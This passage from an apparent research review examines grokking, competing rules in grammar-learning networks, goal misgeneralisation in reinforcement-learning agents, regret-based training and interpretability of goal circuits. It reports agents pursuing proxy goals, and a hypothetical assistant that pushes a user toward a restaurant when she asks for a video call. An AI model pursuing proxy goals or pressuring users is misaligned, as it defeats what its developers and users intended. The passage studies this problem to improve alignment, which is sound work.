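Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and weaker penalties made grokking take longer. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example, and Doshi and colleagues' networks could generalise without it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly.

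Later work supports the view that weight decay helps but isn't essential. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that networks that grokked modular addition without weight decay had wave patterns similar to those Nanda and colleagues reported, although the paper calls this evidence very superficial. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that delayed generalisation can happen without weight decay in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, a penalty can change the length of the delay or prevent the learner from reaching the target accuracy.

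Whether a particular run groks can also depend on tiny differences in rounding. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied networks with about 12,000 parameters. In one set of ten runs on addition modulo 10, with weight decay at 0.1, every network grokked. But the paper also found that changing the order in which the computer added numbers, which affects only the rounding, could determine whether an individual run grokked. Such changes had no detectable effect on the average share of runs that grokked.

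A developer could therefore predict fairly well how often such networks will generalise, but not always whether a particular network will. This is a serious qualification to the compression view, because forecasting how a deployed system will behave means making a prediction about one network.

### Clocks, pizzas and a common algorithm

Networks that all generalise may still use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much they could use attention, the mechanism that determines how a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use Nanda and colleagues' method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, while those with attention fixed at a constant value tended to use a different method, the pizza.

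A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On the 12-number circle, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. All pairs with the answer 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, or the pair of opposite slices that contains the midpoint. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have a different answer from 2 and 8, but both midpoints are at the centre. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three circles together.

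Other networks combined the clock and pizza algorithms, and many used neither. Among one-layer transformers that got every unseen sum right, only about 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%.

Much of this variety came from differences in network design, which a developer would know about in advance, so not all of it is evidence of path dependence. But Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in the starting weights could also lead to a different algorithm.

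McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the algorithms are less different than they look. They compare them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a calculation into smaller ones. To find 10 + 3 modulo 12, for example, it's enough to know the remainders when the sum is divided by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 1, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 for which that is true, so the answer is 1. Networks do something similar but less exact. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of nearby candidates, and several circles together leave only one. This works even for a prime modulus such as 59, and the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

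Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and found almost identical disc-shaped patterns in both in the first layer after attention, where the two methods should differ. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A third design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, produced a doughnut-shaped pattern. The disc is a flattened version of this doughnut.

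Researchers had also thought multiplication required a different, much messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network adds the exponents 2 and 3, using the same kind of circular method as before. The solution had looked disordered because earlier analyses looked for the wave patterns of ordinary addition.

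The evidence that training settles on one algorithm is stronger than it was in 2023, but whether networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail we compare. McCracken and colleagues compare their common algorithm to a standard procedure that programmers can implement in several ways. Networks may share the procedure and still differ in details, such as which circles they use. Varma and colleagues suspect that the random starting weights determine this choice, and that some choices are more efficient than others. Some claims of universality have also failed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the circle method to a wider family of mathematical operations, including permutations, but Stander and colleagues later found a different kind of circuit in networks trained on permutations under the same conditions.

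Networks can also store the same features more or less compactly. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, showed how to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and how to remove it from arithmetic. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, used a related technique, multiplying the starting weights by different amounts, to make some networks grok and others generalise steadily. Both groups learned the same wave patterns for addition modulo 113, but some of the networks that generalised steadily could be compressed much further. In the most extreme case, deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%, about five times the compression that grokked networks allowed.

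That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that grokking reveals a search for the shortest description, because the grokked networks were not the most compact ones. However, larger training batches removed the difference, so steady training doesn't always produce more compact networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tries to exploit this kind of dependence on the training method by comparing learning rules on the same data and starting weights to see which leads to a desirable solution.

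### Language-model pretraining

Unlike these small networks, large language models usually train on each text about once and have to learn thousands of tasks together. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten stages in the training of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training texts by when the model's error on them became low and stayed low, then paired each group with similar test questions.

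In the groups the researchers examined, accuracy on the test questions rose some time after the error on the matching texts had levelled off. This delay was generally longer for texts that took longer to learn. The model improved at mathematics and coding only after learning many more texts than it needed for general knowledge questions. The model as a whole did not switch from memorising to generalising at a single moment.

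OLMoE sends each text through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, so Li and colleagues could also record each text's route. Even after the error had levelled off, related texts increasingly followed similar routes, which suggests that the model was replacing separate solutions with shared ones. However, the researchers count a text as memorised whenever the model's error on it is low, and a general method would also produce low error. Their results are good evidence of delayed improvement, but weaker evidence that the model had first stored individual cases.

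If large models generalise topic by topic, a model may have a general algorithm for arithmetic but rely on stored cases elsewhere, perhaps including in situations that reveal its goals. A developer therefore can't expect a single answer about whether the model has a general algorithm.

### One finite table

A more basic limitation of grokking as evidence about goals is that it shows generalisation within a distribution and doesn't test what a network will do outside it. Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a random 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The test sums therefore came from the same distribution as the training sums, and the network had already met the same numbers in other combinations.

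This design doesn't allow such a test, because the network has one symbol for each number from 0 to 112 and so can't be given 150 + 3. Any two networks that complete the table correctly agree on every possible input, whether they use the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or another one. Finding several algorithms, or a common one, therefore doesn't show whether trained networks will behave alike in new situations.

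We could make the arithmetic more like the problem of goals by training a network only on pairs that add up to less than 12. "Add, and start again from 0 after 11" and "add, but never go above 11" are both general algorithms, and both would fit the training pairs and any unseen pairs with sums below 12. They would differ only on larger sums such as 10 + 3, where the first gives 1 and the second gives 11. Efficiency might favour one of them, but we couldn't use the network's success on unseen pairs with small sums to determine which it had learned.

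### When two rules of grammar fit

Experiments on grammar come closer to this situation. In one task, a network learns to turn statements into questions. For example, "The cat does chase the birds that do sing" becomes "Does the cat chase the birds that do sing?" The network could learn a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce the right question for every statement in the training data.

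The hierarchical and linear rules turn "The cat that doesn't purr does bite" into different questions. The hierarchical rule produces "Does the cat that doesn't purr bite?", and the linear rule produces "Doesn't the cat that purr does bite?" Researchers use sentences like this as an out-of-distribution test, on which the linear rule scores 0% and the hierarchical rule 100%.

Earlier studies had concluded that transformers prefer the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that those studies had stopped training too early. When they kept training long after accuracy on ordinary sentences had stopped improving, many networks slowly switched to the hierarchical rule. Average accuracy on the unusual sentences reached 80% on tasks where earlier work had reported less than 20%. But the switch happened mostly in networks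 of medium depth, and some runs failed even at that depth.

These networks moved from a linear rule with a limited range to a more general rule, though no training question required the change. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking and describe it as a shift from memorisation, but the linear rule is more a heuristic than memorisation, since it also works on new sentences of the ordinary kind.

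The compression view may explain this. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes earlier work showing that an ideal Bayesian learner can find a hierarchical grammar from the kind of speech children hear. That grammar is simpler than a linear one that fits the speech equally well. If networks resemble such a learner, the rule they learn should depend on which grammar gives the simplest account of all their data, including data from other tasks.

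*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) reports a similar result for networks trained both to form questions and to repeat some statements unchanged. When the repeated statements often had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The cat that doesn't purr does bite", the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule for forming questions. When no repeated statement had such a clause, none of the 50 runs learned that rule. Sentences with these clauses are hard to handle by looking only at neighbouring words, so a network that has to repeat them benefits from tracking their structure, which it can then also use to form questions. The statements in the repetition task therefore determined which of the two rules the networks learned for questions.

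The outcome was much less predictable when the statements were mixed. Qin and colleagues trained networks on mixes such as 10% statements favouring the linear rule and 90% favouring the hierarchical one. Between runs, they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. All the networks scored 100% on ordinary questions. On the unusual ones, some runs kept swinging between high and low accuracy, while the rest settled near either 0% or 100%. High path dependence predicts this pattern, in which networks agree throughout training and then follow opposite rules out of distribution.

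Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures. With fewer than 5, networks memorised how to handle the structures they had seen and couldn't generalise to others. With between 5 and 20, training was often unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably committed to a general rule. The content of the data determined which rule they learned. When nearly all the statements favoured the linear rule, greater variety made networks commit to that rule, and they then consistently failed on the unusual questions.

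This matches the two conditions that Langosco and colleagues give for goal misgeneralisation, in which varied training makes an agent competent but a correlated proxy leaves its goal undetermined. It also supports part of the compression view, because the data did predict the rule when they favoured one side strongly enough. But the networks were small, their vocabulary was only 72 words, and a rule for ordering words is much simpler than a goal. Still, even with full knowledge of the mixed data and the training method, someone could have predicted only that a stable network would end near 0% or 100%. To find out which, they would have needed to know the random seed and probably to run the training.

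## Which goal an agent learns when several fit its training

Networks that learned to form questions could follow either of two grammatical rules that fit all their examples. The same problem arises with goals in reinforcement learning. If an agent is competent in new situations, and several goals would have earned it the same reward in training, something other than reward must determine which goal it pursues. This could be how simple each goal is, the exact mix of training situations, or the order in which the agent encountered those situations. Researchers first demonstrated the problem in simple video games in 2022, and later experiments have tested each of these explanations.

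### Coins, cheese and keys

In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agent that ran past misplaced coins was playing CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching the coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level.

The researchers then trained more agents, with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made agents much less likely to miss it and run to the end, and higher percentages helped more. An agent that ignored the coin would still sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often agents ran into an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training hit the visible coin more often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on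 them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no such influence. In their experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse searches mazes for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because a mouse that heads for the corner loses little when the cheese is nearby, whereas an agent that runs past a coin loses all its points.

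A proxy can also stop matching the intended goal when the proportions of objects change between training and testing. In a game with keys and chests, the agent needs one key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by collecting every key it could. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys on the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to value keys because keys were more common than rewards.

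Something similar can happen without games or reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the model asked the user for their values and then answered. Gopher's instructions were to answer as soon as it knew all the values. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when a user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user had told it. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which was consistent with all ten samples.

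### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent might have been running to the right or heading for the wall where the coin had always been. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent consists of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor's choices. When the researchers gave the critic 950 images from different points in the levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In games with the permeable wall, its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. The critic had therefore learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to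 move right, even though they had trained on the same games and shared the layers that process the image.

This result is a problem for predicting a goal from training data, because one training run produced two different goals. The difference between them had no effect until someone changed the wall. A developer who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

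### Whether the simplest goal wins

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account of goal misgeneralisation does not predict which goal an agent will learn, only that more than one is possible. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed that agents by default learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. A simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to end up somewhere on the surface.

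The post applied this rule to another of Shah and colleagues' games, in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent can also pick up shields, which destroy any monster that runs into it. Some agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then played 200-step games. These agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, when they could have been collecting apples. "Collect shields and apples" is simpler than "collect shields while there are monsters, and otherwise collect apples". But the agents shifted somewhat towards apples, so their behaviour fell between the two goals. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, collected apples and shields almost exactly as agents trained on 200-step games did.

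The rule explains these results only after the fact, and it relies on how simple a goal sounds in English. A commenter on the post suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than the simplicity of the finished solution.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tested the idea with an actual measure of complexity. They extended the free-energy formula of singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret (how far an agent's average reward falls short of the best possible). The formula implies that an ideal learner will first favour simple policies with high regret and later switch to complex ones with low regret. They then used ordinary methods to train an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the games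 and in a random place in the rest.

The agent's behaviour went through three phases. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top left, going through the cheese if it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient λ, the measure of complexity, rose sharply.

This is good evidence for part of the compression view. In the middle phase the agent was competent and had something very like the corner proxy, even though most of its training games counted against that goal. If training had stopped there, the result would have been a case of goal misgeneralisation. Further training corrected the agent's goal because the games distinguished the cheese from the corner. But the researchers estimated λ for policies that training had already produced. The experiment therefore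 supports a general trend from simple to complex, but does not show that anyone could have predicted the proxy.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Colour and shape should make a good test of predictions from simplicity because both are easy to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Colour seems simpler than shape, since the agent receives each pixel's colour directly but has to work out a shape from many pixels.

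In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this preference by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million games. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redesigned the objects and used a smaller maze. The first agent they trained in this maze still preferred the gem.

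They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which also determined the training mazes. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it over the gem, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace these differences to the way computers store images. An agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. If it relies on the green grid, a green line looks like the line it trained on, while a red line looks different. When the researchers replaced the patterned backgrounds with black ones and offered the agents a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, with many showing no strong preference. An agent's preference between these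 two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice between two grids.

A few agents were very unusual. Of 512 that learned to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a single agent would have had a small chance of getting one like this, and might never have noticed its preference.

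In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour.

| Study | Goal in training | Choice in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Yellow line | Yellow gem or red line | Gem in 89% of trials |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Yellow line | Yellow gem or red line | Most agents preferred the gem |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Yellow line | Yellow gem or green line | Agents divided, many preferring the line |
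| Brown and Young | Twelve coloured shapes | Pairs drawn from 24 objects | Shape usually had more influence |

These experiments used different networks, images and objects, so they do not contradict each other. Brown and Young's agents received larger images, and their red and blue objects each used only one of the three grids. Earlier research on image classifiers also found that convolutional networks, the type these agents use, tend to favour shape. Even within Brown and Young's study, the preference depended on the objects. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

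Someone who had concluded from the earlier results that networks find colour simpler than shape would have predicted many of the 2026 results wrongly. A useful measure of simplicity has to account for the particular network and how it receives its input. Even a perfect measure could not have been used to predict whether an agent would learn the red grid or the green grid if the two solutions were equally simple. In such cases, the compression view can at best be used to predict what share of agents will learn each goal, which is of limited help to a developer with one agent to deploy.

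### Early goals that persist

Brown and Young mainly asked how an agent's training history affects what it pursues later. They used twelve goal objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on every red or black object, which gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents. For a later part of the study, they trained another 190 agents with an irrelevant object in the maze during some stages, for a total of 298.

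For testing, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair. When they fitted one score per object to an agent's results on three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, so it was not simply pursuing the last goal it had trained on. Nothing in the second stage trained this preference away, because those mazes contained no blue diamonds and valuing them did not hurt the agent's performance.

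Early goals also affected what agents learned next. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Training order could make a large difference when the two goals shared a colour or a shape, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when they shared neither.

### Calculating preferences from a training history

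Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the real network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It uses these numbers to calculate a value for each colour and shape.

All ten numbers start at the same slightly negative value. The value v of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the simulated agent reaches its goal object with probability p = σ(v), where σ again turns a number into a probability. The method then takes 100 small steps, each of which adjusts the ten numbers to increase

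J = p + τh(p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second contains h(p), which measures how uncertain the outcome is. Because h(p) is largest when p is one half, it prevents the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The two terms balance when v = 1/τ. If there is a second stage, the simulation continues from the numbers the first stage produced. To predict a choice between objects A and B, the method makes the chances of reaching A, B and neither proportional to e<sup>v<sub>A</sub></sup>, e<sup>v<sub>B</sub></sup> and 1.

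Some features gain value faster than others, and training on one can raise or lower the value of another. A table of 55 numbers represents these effects. Brown and Young fitted this table, τ and the starting value to the agents' observed choices, using the same 57 numbers for all 298 agents. The fitted τ was 0.698, so training pushes the value of a goal object towards 1/0.698 ≈ 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent reaches the object about 81% of the time.

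A simplified calculation shows why early goals inhibit later ones. It uses the fitted learning strengths for red (4.5), diamonds (3.5) and crosses (8.9), but ignores how features affect each other and starts every value at zero. Training on an object then raises its value to 1.43, and the increase is split between its colour and its shape in proportion to their strengths.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
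|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

An agent that has trained on the red diamond already values red at 0.81. The value of a red cross therefore has to rise by only 0.62 to reach 1.43, and the cross shape gets only part of that increase. In both orders, the simulated agent ends up preferring the shape it learned first. A similar effect occurs in animal conditioning, where an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

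Brown and Young compared the full method with simpler versions, including one that ignored the order of the stages and one that used only the last goal. The table gives the average error in the predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Error over all agents | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
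| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Excluding near-ties, the full method correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of pairs. On a measure that ignored games in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.0%. No method that adds up feature values could have had an error below 0.125 over all the agents, even with separate values for each agent.

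Brown and Young conclude that the goals of such agents are path dependent, but only the effects of order directly contradict the compression view. Most of the improvement in prediction came from knowing which goals an agent had trained on, and little from knowing their order. Someone who holds the compression view can explain the benefit of knowing the goals by treating both stages as a single body of data and predicting that every goal in it will influence what the agent learns. The effects of order were small on average, although they mattered more when the method had to predict two-stage agents without having been fitted to any.

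Adding up separate values for colours and shapes successfully describes the agents' behaviour, which fits the heuristics view fairly well. An agent trained on red crosses behaved more as if red things and crosses each attracted it than as if it had the single goal of reaching red crosses. Because the method describes only behaviour, this does not settle what is inside the network.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, and trained each agent with only one random seed. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, some of the remaining error may come from chance differences between runs, which nobody could predict from the training history. Brown and Young also suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of early goals and prominent features.

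### Training on the agent's worst mistakes

Developers may not need to predict which goal an agent will learn if they can make the wrong one substantially lower the agent's training score. In ordinary training, a wrong goal may barely lower it. For example, if scores range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one, an agent with the proxy goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore leave the proxy in place.

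*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes judging an agent by its regret on the worst mix of levels an adversary can find. If a mouse ignores cheese that is away from the corner, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The paper proves that if the agent's regret on the worst mix is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score will be within ε of the best on any other mix of the same levels, including those it meets after training.

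The adversary needs to look for high regret and not just low scores. An impossible maze has no regret, because even the best agent would score nothing there. When the researchers used an adversary that minimised the score, about 80% of the mazes it collected in one game were impossible, and the agents learned very little.

The researchers tested the method on three games based on Langosco and colleagues' experiments, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents in the corner game and the keys game learned the proxy unless the share was about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods keep the levels where they estimate the agent's regret to be highest and train on those more often. In the corner game, all of them succeeded with 1% of distinguishing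 levels. The most advanced one also made altered copies of difficult levels, and when it was given the best possible score for each level, it performed well at every share above zero in all three games.

Outside such games, the best possible score is usually unknown. When the method estimated that score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. Agents rarely scored well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the method probably underestimated the best possible score there and missed the levels most needed for training.

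Training for longer with the ordinary method only partly substituted for regret-based methods. In the dish game, when 0.1% of training levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy after 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

### Two readings of the 2% result

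The CoinRun result can be taken as evidence that goal misgeneralisation is easy to correct. Misplacing the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough, which is about 2,000 levels if Langosco and colleagues used their usual 100,000. The agent learned to get the coin in levels it had never seen, rather than storing the 2% as exceptions, so the tendency to generalise that had made it skilful also helped the correction to spread. Developers who find a proxy goal may therefore need fairly few examples to remove it, although 2% is not a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points out that Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares, and its own games sometimes needed about 10%.

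On a more pessimistic reading, the fix was easy only because the researchers already knew what the proxy was, and moved the coin because it had always been at the end. Shah and colleagues stress that it is hard to anticipate every kind of variety training should include, since many conditions stay the same throughout without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, always in restaurants. When the pandemic comes and she asks for a video call, it tries to persuade her to meet at a restaurant instead. Varying the meeting place in training would have been easy, but before the pandemic the assistant's trainers had little reason to think of it.

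The regret-based methods partly answer this objection, because the adversary searches for the agent's mistakes without needing a description of the proxy. But it can find only mistakes that the available levels can expose. When no training level separated the cheese from the corner, the methods succeeded only if they could edit levels by moving the cheese. Moving walls and the mouse's starting position was not enough. Developers would still have to build a sufficiently varied set of situations, though they would no longer have to know which variation mattered.

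They would also need a correct reward in those situations. This is easy to provide when the goal is to reach a piece of cheese. It is much harder in Friedl and colleagues' example of an agent that learns to check code from an engineer's labels. An adversary could select the code whose faults the engineer misses, but the engineer would label it wrongly, so an honest agent would appear to have higher regret than one that predicts the engineer's opinion.

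## What circuit studies show about goals inside networks

If a network had a goal slot, researchers could redirect the agent by changing the slot's contents. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot and expect to find only heuristics. An early test used one of Langosco and colleagues' simulated mice, which had trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner.

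### Two goals in a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short.

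The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers had allowed for the number of steps. An agent that planned the shortest route would not need this distance, because cheese just behind a wall may take a long detour to reach. The researchers infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, though they are more confident about the effect of steps. This fits the heuristics view, but a single rule that weighed the cheese against the corner could also produce the pattern, and the predictions were still wrong in more than one maze in six.

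The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They inspected these grids and found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used this information, they ran it on one maze while replacing the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information that affects it.

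A broader check, over all the open squares in 30 mazes, gave weaker results. Replacing the 11 channels changed the mouse's move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese positions were unrelated and 0.88% when they matched. Replacing 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. The differences may be small because most squares in a maze offer little choice of move.

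### Why the edit only partly redirected the mouse

Mini and colleagues raised one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels, a number in channel 55, to 5.5. The mouse then often went to the part of the maze that this number represented, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. In other mazes it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure how well they could steer the mouse, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-move route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. It could still reach the square after some wrong turns, but the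 edits gave only loose control.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. The corner also still attracted the mouse. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the corner, where the mouse often ignored real cheese as well.

It is also debatable whether the edit changed the mouse's goal, since it may only have changed where the network registered cheese, as a decoy would mislead a real mouse. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports this interpretation. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it usually made the mouse behave as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. If the vector controlled how strongly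 the mouse valued cheese, adding it should have had some effect.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". They changed where the mouse headed without further training and with its maze-solving skills intact, which is part of what a goal slot would allow. But they did not make the mouse seek a different kind of object, and its attractions to cheese and to the corner both remained in the network throughout.

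### How a network plans in Sokoban

The mouse could do fairly well by reacting to what was nearby. Sokoban, a puzzle game, requires more foresight. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure. Earlier researchers had suspected that networks of this design plan ahead, partly because the networks solved more levels when given extra time before the first move.

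The network has 96 channels, and 59 of them, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, hold its plan. Each path channel is a map of the level, and most of the simpler ones stand for a single direction. A high value on a square in a "down" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it down. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a down channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a right channel is active on the next two.

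The network builds these routes with plan-extension kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square. If a down channel is active on a box's square, a kernel activates the same channel on the square below, which extends the route by one step. Other kernels work backwards from the targets, so the network searches from both ends at once. Others pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so routes continue straight where they can.

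When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values in the path channel. The kernels spread these values back along the route and erase it, and an alternative can then develop from an earlier square. In one level, the researchers forced the values near a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. If two good routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is left.

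Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them, and the share fell by 41.3%. In a separate test, they changed the values in the box-movement channels to indicate a different move, and the agent made that move 86.3% of the time.

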